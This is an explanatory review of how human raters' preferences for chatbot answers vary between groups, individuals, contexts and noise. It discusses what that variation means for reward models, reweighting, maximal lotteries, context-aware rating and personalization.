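How well a rater's country predicts that rater's choices depends on how large the gap in taste between countries is compared with all the other variation in ratings. This is true even if the gap remains after researchers adjust for everything else that differs between the countries.

### Four sources of variation

Groups can have different averages, and people in the same group can have different tastes. One person can also want different things in different situations, such as a list for a recipe and a paragraph for a letter of condolence. Finally, a person who sees the same pair again may choose differently for no lasting reason, which is noise. If $y$ is 1 when a rater chooses the list and 0 when the rater chooses the paragraph, its variance splits into four parts:

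$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = \sigma^2_{\text{group}} + \sigma^2_{\text{person}} + \sigma^2_{\text{situation}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}.$$

In an invented example, two groups of equal size contain two types of people. List-lovers choose a list over prose 80% of the time, and prose-lovers do so 30% of the time. List-lovers make up 60% of group A and 40% of group B, so group A chooses the list 60% of the time and group B 50%. Half of the questions ask for instructions and half for personal advice. Everyone chooses the list 15 percentage points more often than usual for instructions and 15 points less often for advice.

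| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Between the groups | 0.0025 | 1% |
| Between people in the same group | 0.0600 | 24% |
| Between situations for one person | 0.0225 | 9% |
| Noise | 0.1625 | 66% |

A study with about 400 independent comparisons per group would probably detect the 10-point gap, yet the gap accounts for only 1% of the variation in choices. Always guessing that a rater will choose the list would be right 55% of the time. Knowing the rater's group would not improve that average, since guesses would be right 60% of the time for group A and 50% for group B. Knowing whether the individual rater tends to prefer lists or prose would raise it to 75%.

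To measure the four parts separately, researchers need several judgments per person and repeats of the same comparison. The several judgments distinguish a person's taste from noise, and the repeats distinguish noise from a reaction to that particular pair of answers. HUMAINE has roughly one comparison per participant, so it can show a gap between age groups but not how much people of the same age differ in taste.

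### Three raters and their emojis

Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, divided the variation in ratings in this way on a small scale. Three fluent Bangla speakers scored how well emojis captured the emotion of 290 sentences, with one set of emojis from each of eight language models. Apart from differences between the models' averages, 29.1% of the variation came from some raters giving higher scores than others, and 7.3% from some sentences getting higher scores than others. Another 22.9% came from raters disagreeing about which sentences deserved high scores, and 32.6% was residual.

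The most generous rater gave an average score of 4.35 out of 5 and the least generous 2.86, but such differences would cancel out when a rater chooses between two sets of emojis for the same sentence. The residual variation matters more for preference comparisons. It combines a rater's liking for a particular set of emojis with noise, and the data can't separate the two because no rater scored the same set twice.

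The three raters differed in taste. Each additional emoji went with a score 0.33 points higher from one rater and 0.09 points higher from another, while the third showed no significant preference. All three rated the same Bangla sentences, so neither language nor topic explains the difference. A single average for "Bangla speakers" would have described none of them well. However, three people are too few to show how common each taste is among Bangla speakers, and emoji summaries are very different from chatbot answers.

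### Value profiles

Demographic labels may miss most of the variation between people. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a description based on a person's behavior captures more of it. A value profile is a short, plain-language description of the values that could explain a person's ratings. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, read some of a person's ratings and wrote the profile. A smaller model then used the profile to predict that person's other ratings. The researchers tested the smaller model on people whose ratings it had not seen in training, and compared predictions based on profiles with predictions based on demographics and on the raw ratings.

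They measured how much each kind of information about a rater $r$ improved the predictions:

$$I = \text{average of } \big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] - \text{average of } \big[-\log p(y \mid x, r)\big],$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the person's actual rating $y$ of item $x$. On a survey of American opinions, profiles reduced the average from 0.987 to 0.870, a gain of 0.117. Up to 32 raw ratings gave a gain of 0.158, so the profile kept 74% of the predictive information.

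Across the four large datasets, profiles kept 71% to 94%. The 94% comes from ValuePrism, where the "raters" are individual values, rights and duties rather than people. For human raters, the range is 71% to 76%. The table shows how often the model predicted ratings correctly in the datasets with human raters and demographic information, except a small set of British opinions.

| Dataset | Nothing about the rater | All demographics | Value profile | Raw ratings |
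|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion survey | 52.0% | 61.0% | 60.3% | 62.3% |
| Hate speech | 70.5% | 70.7% | 74.8% | 76.3% |
| DICES (safety) | 71.8% | 71.6% | 75.7% | 77.0% |
| PRISM (chat preferences) | 56.6% | 58.6% | 60.4% | 58.0% |

Demographics helped substantially only in the opinion survey, where they included political party and ideology. Ideology alone gave 59.2%, while sex and education each gave 52.1%, almost the same as having no information about the respondent.

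Sorensen and colleagues also sorted raters into a few clusters, each with one shared profile. In DICES, two clusters gave 75.6% accuracy, against 71.6% for grouping raters by their two countries. For hate speech, four clusters gave 72.6%, against 71.4% for grouping raters by the importance of religion in their lives. For the opinion survey, four clusters gave 60.1%, against 59.2% for grouping by ideology. In his dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025), Sorensen calls the clusters "far more predictive than demographic groupings of the same size". That description fits DICES, where the gap was 4 percentage points, much better than the opinion survey, where it was 0.9.

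The comparison also favors the clusters, because the researchers assign each person to a cluster using some of that person's own ratings, while demographic labels use none of them. In DICES, the two clusters mainly separate people who are quick to call a conversation toxic from people who are more tolerant. A general readiness to object, like generosity with scores, would largely cancel out when someone chooses between two answers, so the result may not carry over to style preferences.

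Only the PRISM results concern chat preferences. The model had to predict which of a participant's two highest-rated opening answers the participant rated higher. Some of the cluster descriptions mention style, contrasting "Appreciates simplicity" with "Appreciates nuanced and comprehensive answers". But Sorensen and colleagues warn that results from their smaller datasets are noisy, and the PRISM figures in the table have margins of error of around 2 points. Accuracy also reached 60.4% with a variable that, judging by its name, records only the order in which the survey listed its preference questions. That order should be unrelated to taste, so reaching the same 60.4% with a value profile is weak evidence that profiles help here.

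### Predicting people from their demographics

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether a model can learn to predict individuals' ratings from their age, gender, race and education. The researchers combined five datasets with 147,648 ratings by 2,614 people in the United States.

| Task | What people rated | Texts | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy | Tweets | 1,993 | 261 |
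| Offensiveness | Reddit comments | 1,500 | 262 |
| Politeness | Emails | 3,718 | 506 |
| Safety | Chatbot conversations from DICES | 350 | 104 |
| Sentiment | Tweets | 14,071 | 1,481 |

None of the tasks measured which chatbot answer people preferred. Only the safety task involves chatbots, and only the politeness task covers something close to response style.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating from the text alone, from the text and the person's demographics, or from the text and an ID number for that person. For new ratings by people in the training data, demographics improved the predictions a little and the ID number improved them much more. For people who weren't in the training data, demographics gave a negligible improvement over the text alone in all five tasks.

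Orlikowski and colleagues then worked out why demographics had helped with raters the model had seen in training. The gains were largest for raters whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data, and raters with common combinations showed no consistent gain. The model had apparently used rare combinations to identify particular people and learn their habits, rather than learning how, say, older women rate emails.

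The groups may still have rated differently on average, because averages can differ even when knowing a person's group barely helps predict their ratings, as in the invented example. Orlikowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which older people rated texts as more polite. They also cite research in which raters' characteristics explained less than 10% of the variation in ratings, and they suggest that the predictions are weak because the effects are small, not because the model failed. For the safety task, the reason may simply be that a model trained on fewer than 104 people has little chance of learning how age relates to ratings. Personality might explain more than demographics, but Chevi and colleagues tested it on only ten people.

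### The same choice three days later

People don't always repeat their own choices, so no predictor can be right all the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had originally called it "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

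The researchers compare their own model's accuracy on strong preferences, 72.8%, with the 73.9% and describe it as approaching the participants' consistency. But the repeat rate is not itself the highest accuracy a predictor could reach. If a person chooses answer $A$ with probability $p$ each time, then

$$P(\text{same choice twice}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{best accuracy} = \max(p,\, 1-p).$$

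Someone who chooses $A$ 80% of the time will make the same choice twice only 68% of the time, because either choice could be the unusual one. A predictor that always chooses $A$ will be right 80% of the time. People could also repeat 68% of their choices if they were certain about 36% of pairs and indifferent about the rest, but then the best predictor would be right only 68% of the time. When people repeat 68% of their choices, the highest accuracy a predictor can reach is therefore between 68% and 80%.

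| Original preference | Same answer preferred again | Rate | Ceiling on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 74% to 85% |
| Slight | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 59% to 71% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 68% to 80% |

The ceilings are uncertain, because 34 out of 46 is compatible with a long-run rate from about 60% to 84%, and having only ten people make the choices adds to the uncertainty. Participants who switched to "about the same" also seem to have been counted as inconsistent, which would make the ceilings too low, while any who remembered their earlier answers would make the ceilings too high.

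*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies 44 cases in PRISM in which a participant's scores for the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, differed by 15 to 90 points. The researchers searched for differences of at least 15 points, so these cases don't show how often such differences occur.

If nobody could predict slight preferences more than 71% of the time, an accuracy of 60% is better than it looks. But noise doesn't explain why demographics predict preferences less accurately than a person's own past ratings do, since the same ceiling applies to both.

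### Different tastes or different pictures

Raters with the same taste can also disagree because they pictured different users. One might judge the exercise answers for a student taking notes, and another for a nervous beginner. In that case, the disagreement comes from context that the instructions left out, and calling it a "difference between individuals" is misleading.

Kirk and colleagues warn that pooling ratings indiscriminately treats the hidden contexts of particular raters as if they applied to everyone. *Drift* (2025), a paper on personalizing chatbots, notes that raters' profiles in PRISM may not match the personas they had in mind while rating.

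A rater who always imagines a beginner reading will choose detailed answers as reliably as one who loves detail, and a value profile would describe both in the same way. Consistency over time therefore doesn't show which kind of rater someone is. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) divides the error in people's guesses about others into systematic bias, which includes projection, and random noise, such as fatigue or rounding. Collecting more ratings from each person doesn't distinguish the two raters either, because it averages out the noise but leaves the bias.

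Researchers could get better evidence by giving some raters a specific situation, such as being at home in the evening and wanting to understand the topic before a doctor's appointment, and checking whether they disagree less than raters who get the usual vague instructions. Suppose that, after removing noise, people's rates of choosing lists have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points under vague instructions and 12 in the specified situation. Missing context would then account for $1 - 12^2/20^2$, or 64%, of the variance between people. The study would need several situations, because one that obviously calls for a short answer would make everyone agree whatever their tastes. If the people who choose lists most often in one situation also do so in the others, that would be good evidence of stable taste.

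Existing data offer partial evidence. In PRISM, Chen and colleagues found a link between requests for shorter answers and later scores, which suggests that some tastes last from one conversation to the next. In the memory study, participants judged answers to their own questions, so they had little reason to picture anyone else, and many of their changed choices were probably noise. The Community Alignment dataset would allow a larger check. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, its raters were told to follow their own opinion rather than an external standard, and half of them made at least 67 comparisons. However, these raters could still have imagined different reasons for asking a prepared question.

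### Why a small average difference can still matter

Demographic differences that barely help predict one person's choice can still matter to developers serving whole groups. In the invented example, a chatbot that always writes lists gives group A its preferred format 60% of the time and group B only 50% of the time. Over a million answers to each group, group B gets its preferred format 100,000 fewer times than group A. Random variation in individual choices has little effect on this gap over so many answers.

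Although their results are evidence against demographics as predictors, Sorensen and colleagues still recommend collecting demographic data to check for disparities between groups and to make sure that groups are represented. Demographics also have a practical advantage over clusters. A developer can recruit raters by age or compare satisfaction among older and younger users, but can assign people to clusters only after they have rated something.

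This argument requires evidence that a group is worse off, and even then the group's average is a poor guide to how to treat its members. Switching everyone in group B to paragraphs wouldn't help, since they choose paragraphs half the time. If the chatbot instead gave each person the format that person usually chooses, members of group A would get the format they prefer 76% of the time and members of group B 74%. Both groups would be better off, and the gap would shrink from 10 points to 2.

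## What group differences do to a trained model

If a reward model gives each answer a single score for everyone, a chatbot trained with it can't give each person the format they're used to. When groups disagree, the score follows the majority of raters, which depends on whom the developers recruited.

### How the pool decides

In an invented example, group A chooses a short answer over a long one 45% of the time, and group B does so 65% of the time. If group A supplies 80% of the ratings, the short answer gets 49% of all choices, and the reward model scores the long answer slightly higher. If each group supplies half, the short answer gets 55% and scores higher. The long answer scores higher only when group A supplies more than 75% of the ratings.

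Training then exaggerates the majority's preference. Suppose the chatbot starts out writing each version half the time, and training reaches the ideal solution described earlier with $\beta = 0.1$. The last two columns show how often a member of each group gets the version that person would have chosen.

| Ratings from group A | Short answers the chatbot writes | Group A gets its choice | Group B gets its choice |
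|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 51% | 47% |
| 50% | 88% | 46% | 61% |

Recruiting equal numbers costs group A 5 points and gains group B 14.

The groups could also give these ratings because they picture different users. Suppose everyone chooses the short answer 80% of the time for a reader on a phone and 40% of the time for a reader at a desk. If group A pictures a phone in one case out of eight and group B in five out of eight, they will choose the short answer 45% and 65% of the time. The reward model would be the same, but the developers would need to find out where people will read the answers rather than recruit more of either group.

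### Models trained on American and British raters

The most direct test of whether a group of raters affects a chatbot's style appears in an unreviewed forum post. The design is useful because the researchers trained a separate model on each country's raters and then measured how the models wrote. However, the forum's automated filter rejected the post under a rule against work that relies heavily on language models, which is reason enough for caution about the results.

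They used PRISM conversations in which participants could talk about anything, leaving out those about values and controversies. For each of four countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico), they made about 600 pairs from participants' highest-scored and lowest-scored answers. They used direct preference optimization to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model from Alibaba, on each country's pairs.

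The American and British models wrote 290 answers to 30 neutral prompts, and the researchers measured 22 features of each answer. They compared the models with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum when they don't overlap. The average divergence was 0.1474. Divergence was highest for the share of digits (0.219), the number of characters (0.217) and the number of words (0.210), so the researchers concluded that the models differed mainly in formatting and verbosity.

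Only three of the 22 features had reliably different averages, and about one would be expected to pass that test by chance. The American model used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the British model used more question marks. All three differences were below 0.3 standard deviations. Word count did not differ reliably. A classifier using all 22 features correctly identified which model had written an answer 52.7% of the time.

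The researchers don't report a control with random splits of the raters. Two models trained on random halves of the same raters would also write somewhat differently, because they would learn from different pairs and because training involves chance. Repeating such splits many times, as in GRASP's shuffling test, would show how much divergence to expect by chance.

Even two batches of answers from the same model would have a divergence above zero. The researchers sorted each feature's values into 50 bins, which leaves about three answers per model in each bin if the values are evenly spread. Chance alone would then produce an average divergence of about 0.10 with natural logarithms, or 0.14 with base-2 logarithms. Real features probably fill fewer bins, which lowers these figures, but much of the 0.1474 could still be noise. Character and word counts take many values and so fill more bins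 than a count of question marks does, which could help explain why they rank near the top.

Even a real difference between the models might not come from differences in taste. American and British participants wrote their own prompts, so the two models also learned from different topics.

The researchers also tested whether the models had absorbed their raters' opinions by comparing each model's answers to international survey questions with the answers people gave in each country. The American and British models matched their own country slightly better than the other three, by 0.022 and 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the Chilean and Mexican models matched theirs slightly worse. All four confidence intervals included zero. The experiment gives no reliable evidence that opinions transferred, but it could easily have missed a weak effect with such a small model and so few pairs.

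### Stronger evidence on other qualities

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, used a better design to train models on different groups' ratings. Their 1,095 raters, in the United States and Germany, rated answers from the same set of 1,761 prompts and answers about gender, so topic is less likely to explain a difference between groups. The researchers used the same number of ratings from each group in a comparison and repeated the training on seven models.

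Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher for emotional awareness, on a 100-point scale, than models trained on conservatives'. Models trained on White participants' ratings scored about 5 points higher than those trained on Black participants'. Training on women's ratings produced answers about 3.5 points less toxic than training on men's. GPT-4o mini scored the answers and agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

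These results make it more plausible that group differences in style preferences could also affect a trained model. Ali and colleagues measured emotional awareness, which overlaps with tone, but not length or formatting. All seven models learned from the same people, so their consistency doesn't show that other liberals and conservatives would produce the same gap. The main paper doesn't describe a random split of the raters here either.

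The results also suggest that a model may not simply imitate its raters. Conservative and Black participants gave the same kinds of answers higher marks for emotional awareness than liberal and White participants did, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. One possible reason is that generous raters approve answers that stricter raters mark down, so training on their ratings improves the model less.

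### Remedies for differing tastes

If groups do want different things, developers can reweight the ratings, as Petrova and colleagues did when ranking chatbots. Each group's weight is its share of the target population divided by its share of the ratings. In the pooling example, suppose users are split evenly between the two groups but group A supplies 80% of the ratings. Group A's ratings then get a weight of 0.625 and group B's get a weight of 2.5, which brings the short answer's share back to 55%.

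Reweighting makes the result less precise because a few ratings now carry a lot of influence. If $w_i$ is the weight on rating $i$, the effective number of ratings is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In the example, 1,000 weighted ratings are worth about 640 unweighted ones. No weight can represent a group that supplied no ratings.

Developers also have to choose the target population. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind the method, treats this as the central challenge. A company might choose its current users, for example, but some people who disliked the chatbot's style may have already stopped using it. Matching the remaining users would preserve the style that drove the others away. Whatever the target, the reward model still learns one set of preferences for everyone, so reweighting may only change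 which group is dissatisfied.

A minority's taste can also disappear before training begins, if developers combine several ratings of an answer into one. Ali and colleagues tested how well five ways of handling disagreement reduced toxicity. Keeping every rating lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, averaging the ratings lowered it by 0.229, and taking a majority vote lowered it by 0.158. Keeping every rating also supplies more training data, but averaging worked almost as well with one rating per answer, so the extra data can't fully explain the advantage over majority vote. Using only unanimous ratings lowered the score by just 0.039, probably in part because raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers. The method that reduces toxicity most isn't necessarily the one that best preserves tastes in style.

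Another approach is to change how developers pick a winner. A maximal lottery assigns each candidate chatbot a probability of being used. Let $M_{ij}$ be the share of votes that chatbot $i$ wins against chatbot $j$, minus the share it loses. The lottery $p$ is the set of probabilities that does best against its toughest opponent $q$:

$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p}\, \min_{q}\; p^{\top} M q.$$

A chatbot drawn from this lottery wins at least half the time on average against any rival, even if the votes form a cycle in which the first chatbot beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. A single Bradley-Terry score can't represent such a cycle.

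The ordinary maximal lottery still depends on the mix of groups. If the two candidates in the pooling example are a chatbot that always writes short answers and one that always writes long answers, the lottery always picks the long-answer chatbot when group A supplies 80% of the votes and the short-answer chatbot when each group supplies half. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* proposes a robust version that maximizes the lowest win rate over a range of possible mixes. The widest range includes every mix, even one made up entirely of the worst-served group.

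| What users get | Lowest win rate in either group |
|---|---|
| Always long answers | 35%, in group B |
| Always short answers | 45%, in group A |
| Short answers 75% of the time, long ones 25% | 46%, in both groups |

The robust lottery chooses the last row for any mix of raters. It protects group B from the long answers that the first pool favored, but it barely improves on always writing short ones.

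The researchers tested the method on votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), grouped by the language of the prompt, and from HUMAINE, grouped by ethnicity. For pairs of chatbots on LMArena, they calculated how often two different language groups, drawn in proportion to their votes, preferred opposite chatbots. This happened 42% to 47% of the time for the five most disputed pairs. These figures don't describe a typical disagreement, because the pairs are extreme cases and a small language group's preference can reverse by chance.

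The ordinary lottery put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one spread it over four models. On votes held back for testing, the robust version improved results for the worst-served groups and made them modestly worse for the best-served ones. The votes were about whole chatbots, though, not styles. A lottery over styles would also make a chatbot unpredictable, because someone who always wants short answers would still sometimes get a long one. Letting users choose among the selected styles would avoid this.

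### Remedies for missing context

None of these methods helps much if raters disagree because they picture different users. In the phone-and-desk example, reweighting would adjust the shares of two groups with identical tastes, and the reward model would still have no information about which readers have phones.

Developers can instead tell raters who the user is. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) did this with follow-up questions and answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", the added context might be that the user has high blood pressure. Other questions cover the user's expertise, the desired length and level of detail, or whether the user wants step-by-step instructions or a summary. Language models generated the questions and possible answers, and people judged about 76% of the questions important.

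The researchers then had three people compare each pair of answers with or without this context. Context raised agreement among human raters by about 3 to 5 percentage points, though not all increases were statistically significant. It also made evaluators 5 to 7 points less likely to justify a choice by surface properties such as style, and sometimes changed which of two chatbots ranked higher. Before choosing, raters who saw the context had to check whether each answer met every condition, which may have drawn their attention away from style.

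The added context was invented, so greater agreement doesn't show that raters chose what a real user would want. As with personas, raters can still rely on their own taste for anything the description leaves out. Detailed descriptions also take time to read. But missing context may matter more for some groups than others. Malaviya and colleagues found signs that chatbots' default answers best suit people in wealthy Western countries, although human and automated judges agreed only weakly to moderately on this.

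Besides telling raters about the user, developers need to record the deployment context $z$ with each label and fit a reward $r(x,z,A)$ instead of $r(x,A)$. In the phone-and-desk example, that reward would score the short answer 1.39 higher for phone users and the long answer 0.41 higher for desk users. One reward model could then serve both groups, because they agree once the context is known.

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) presents a reward model that takes context as an input. The researchers tested whether existing models follow context by adding an instruction to rate answers at random. A model that fully obeyed would no longer favor the better answer, but the researchers concluded that existing models had significant room for improvement. A reward model can therefore receive the right context and still give it too little weight.

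The researchers also had GPT-4 add context to existing votes from Chatbot Arena. In one version, GPT-4 saw which answer the user preferred before writing the context. The added context is useful for testing a reward model, but context written to fit a vote can explain almost any vote. Recording the context when someone rates an answer is more reliable, but it makes data collection more expensive and helps only if the chatbot has the same information about its real users. An app can easily detect that it is running on a phone, but finding out that someone is tired or preparing for an exam is harder and more intrusive.

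### Learning each user's style

A chatbot could avoid choosing between groups by learning what each user likes. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, tested whether a language model can do this from a user's earlier prompts, without relying on stereotypes about which people like which styles.

They simulated users whose prompts had a recognizable trait, such as enthusiasm, and gave each trait a randomly chosen preference. In one run, enthusiastic users might want persuasive answers; in another, they might want the opposite. If the vector $a_u$ describes user $u$'s traits and the random matrix $C$ links traits to preferences, the user's preferences are

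$$p_u = C\,a_u.$$

A language model scores how strongly an answer shows each quality, and the user's preferences determine whether each quality raises or lowers the reward. Because $C$ is as likely to make a quality liked as disliked, a chatbot that ignores the user gets an average reward of zero, even if the judge tends to favor long or formal answers. By contrast, an ordinary judge of personalization gave a model a higher score when the researchers told the model to act as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about the user.

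The best method was routing, in which a classifier reads the user's earlier prompts, predicts one style preference and adds a matching instruction. With Qwen3.5-27B, routed answers won 1.79 comparisons against ordinary answers for every one they lost, or about 64% excluding ties. When the researchers supplied the user's true strongest preference instead of the classifier's prediction, the ratio rose to 2.88, or about 74%. Lengthening the history to four conversations raised the routing ratio to 2.21.

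Routing also lowered the model's accuracy by 4.5 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and by 10.5 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. On the age questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, accuracy fell by 14.1 points. Spohn and colleagues call the losses generally small, but 14 points is a large loss in exchange for a better tone.

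The random preferences prevent a model from succeeding by relying on stereotypes, but they also make the test artificial. Simulated users' preferences depend entirely on how they write, and the system learns the connection from up to 4,000 other users. Real people who write enthusiastically may share very few preferences in what they read.

*LikeBench* (Rahman, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well chatbots adapt to users over longer periods. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played 50 users with detailed personalities. Each user talked to a chatbot in ten sessions and rated every reply on up to seven qualities, including formality and whether the length suited them. GPT-5 had the highest average, 3.94 out of 5, but scored only 3.49 for length, compared with 3.95 for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 often wrote long, comprehensive answers for users who wanted brief ones.

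The five chatbots hardly adapted over the ten sessions. GPT-5's average trend was almost exactly flat, and the other four declined slightly. The researchers then had each model keep a short summary of the user's apparent preferences and update it after every turn. This raised GPT-5's score to 4.06 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 3.83 to 3.91, but didn't help the other three.

Newer models may do better, but neither test shows how well any model would learn a real person's taste. Both studies used a language model to determine what the users liked, and Rahman and colleagues checked their results by reviewing conversations from only five simulated profiles.

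### Guessing from demographics or asking

A chatbot that has no history with a user could guess a style from the person's age, gender or country. Demographics predict individual ratings poorly, so the guess would often be wrong even if the chatbot had those details right. In the pooling example, giving long answers to everyone in group A and short ones to everyone in group B would still give people the wrong version 45% of the time in group A and 35% of the time in group B.

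The label may also be wrong. In an example from *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), Google's Gemma 2 9B assumed that a man was a woman after he talked about clothing design and other hobbies stereotypically associated with women. For several groups, stereotyped cues influenced what the models inferred about a user even after the user had stated a different identity. These inferences may affect the quality of answers as well as their content. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) objects that this kind of personalization reduces people to "feature vectors" and worsens existing biases.

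Telling a model which group to represent doesn't reliably make it judge as that group would. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, adding a demographic profile raised or lowered a model judge's ratings overall, in a direction with no reliable connection to the group. Without profiles, the judges' politeness ratings were too low, averaging 0.38 against 0.58 for human raters. The profiles tended to raise these ratings, which improved agreement with people. On offensiveness, higher ratings made agreement worse. A model that seems to represent older women well, for example, may therefore only be correcting for ratings that were too low overall.

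*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) reports that most reward models matched a demographic group's opinions less closely when instructed to represent that group. The models also seemed to stereotype some groups more than others.

Asking the user avoids these guesses. Someone who wants short answers can say so without revealing an age or nationality, and a question such as "Do you want a summary or a step-by-step explanation?" can cover both taste and context. The APM results give some indirect support for asking, since the model did much better when the researchers supplied the true preference than when it had to infer one. With the true preference supplied, it also lost less accuracy on all three side tests, including 8.2 points instead of 14.1 on the questions about age.

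Real users won't always describe their preferences as accurately as the simulated users do. They may not know what they want until they see it, and may want something else for the next question. Frequent questions would also annoy people, especially those who want a quick reply. A setting that users can change at any time would require fewer interruptions, and a chatbot could ask only when the possible answers differ a great deal. Neither APM nor LikeBench compares asking with inferring among real users. An experiment could randomly assign people to a chatbot that asks about their preferred style or one that infers it, then measure how often they request a shorter, longer or differently formatted answer.
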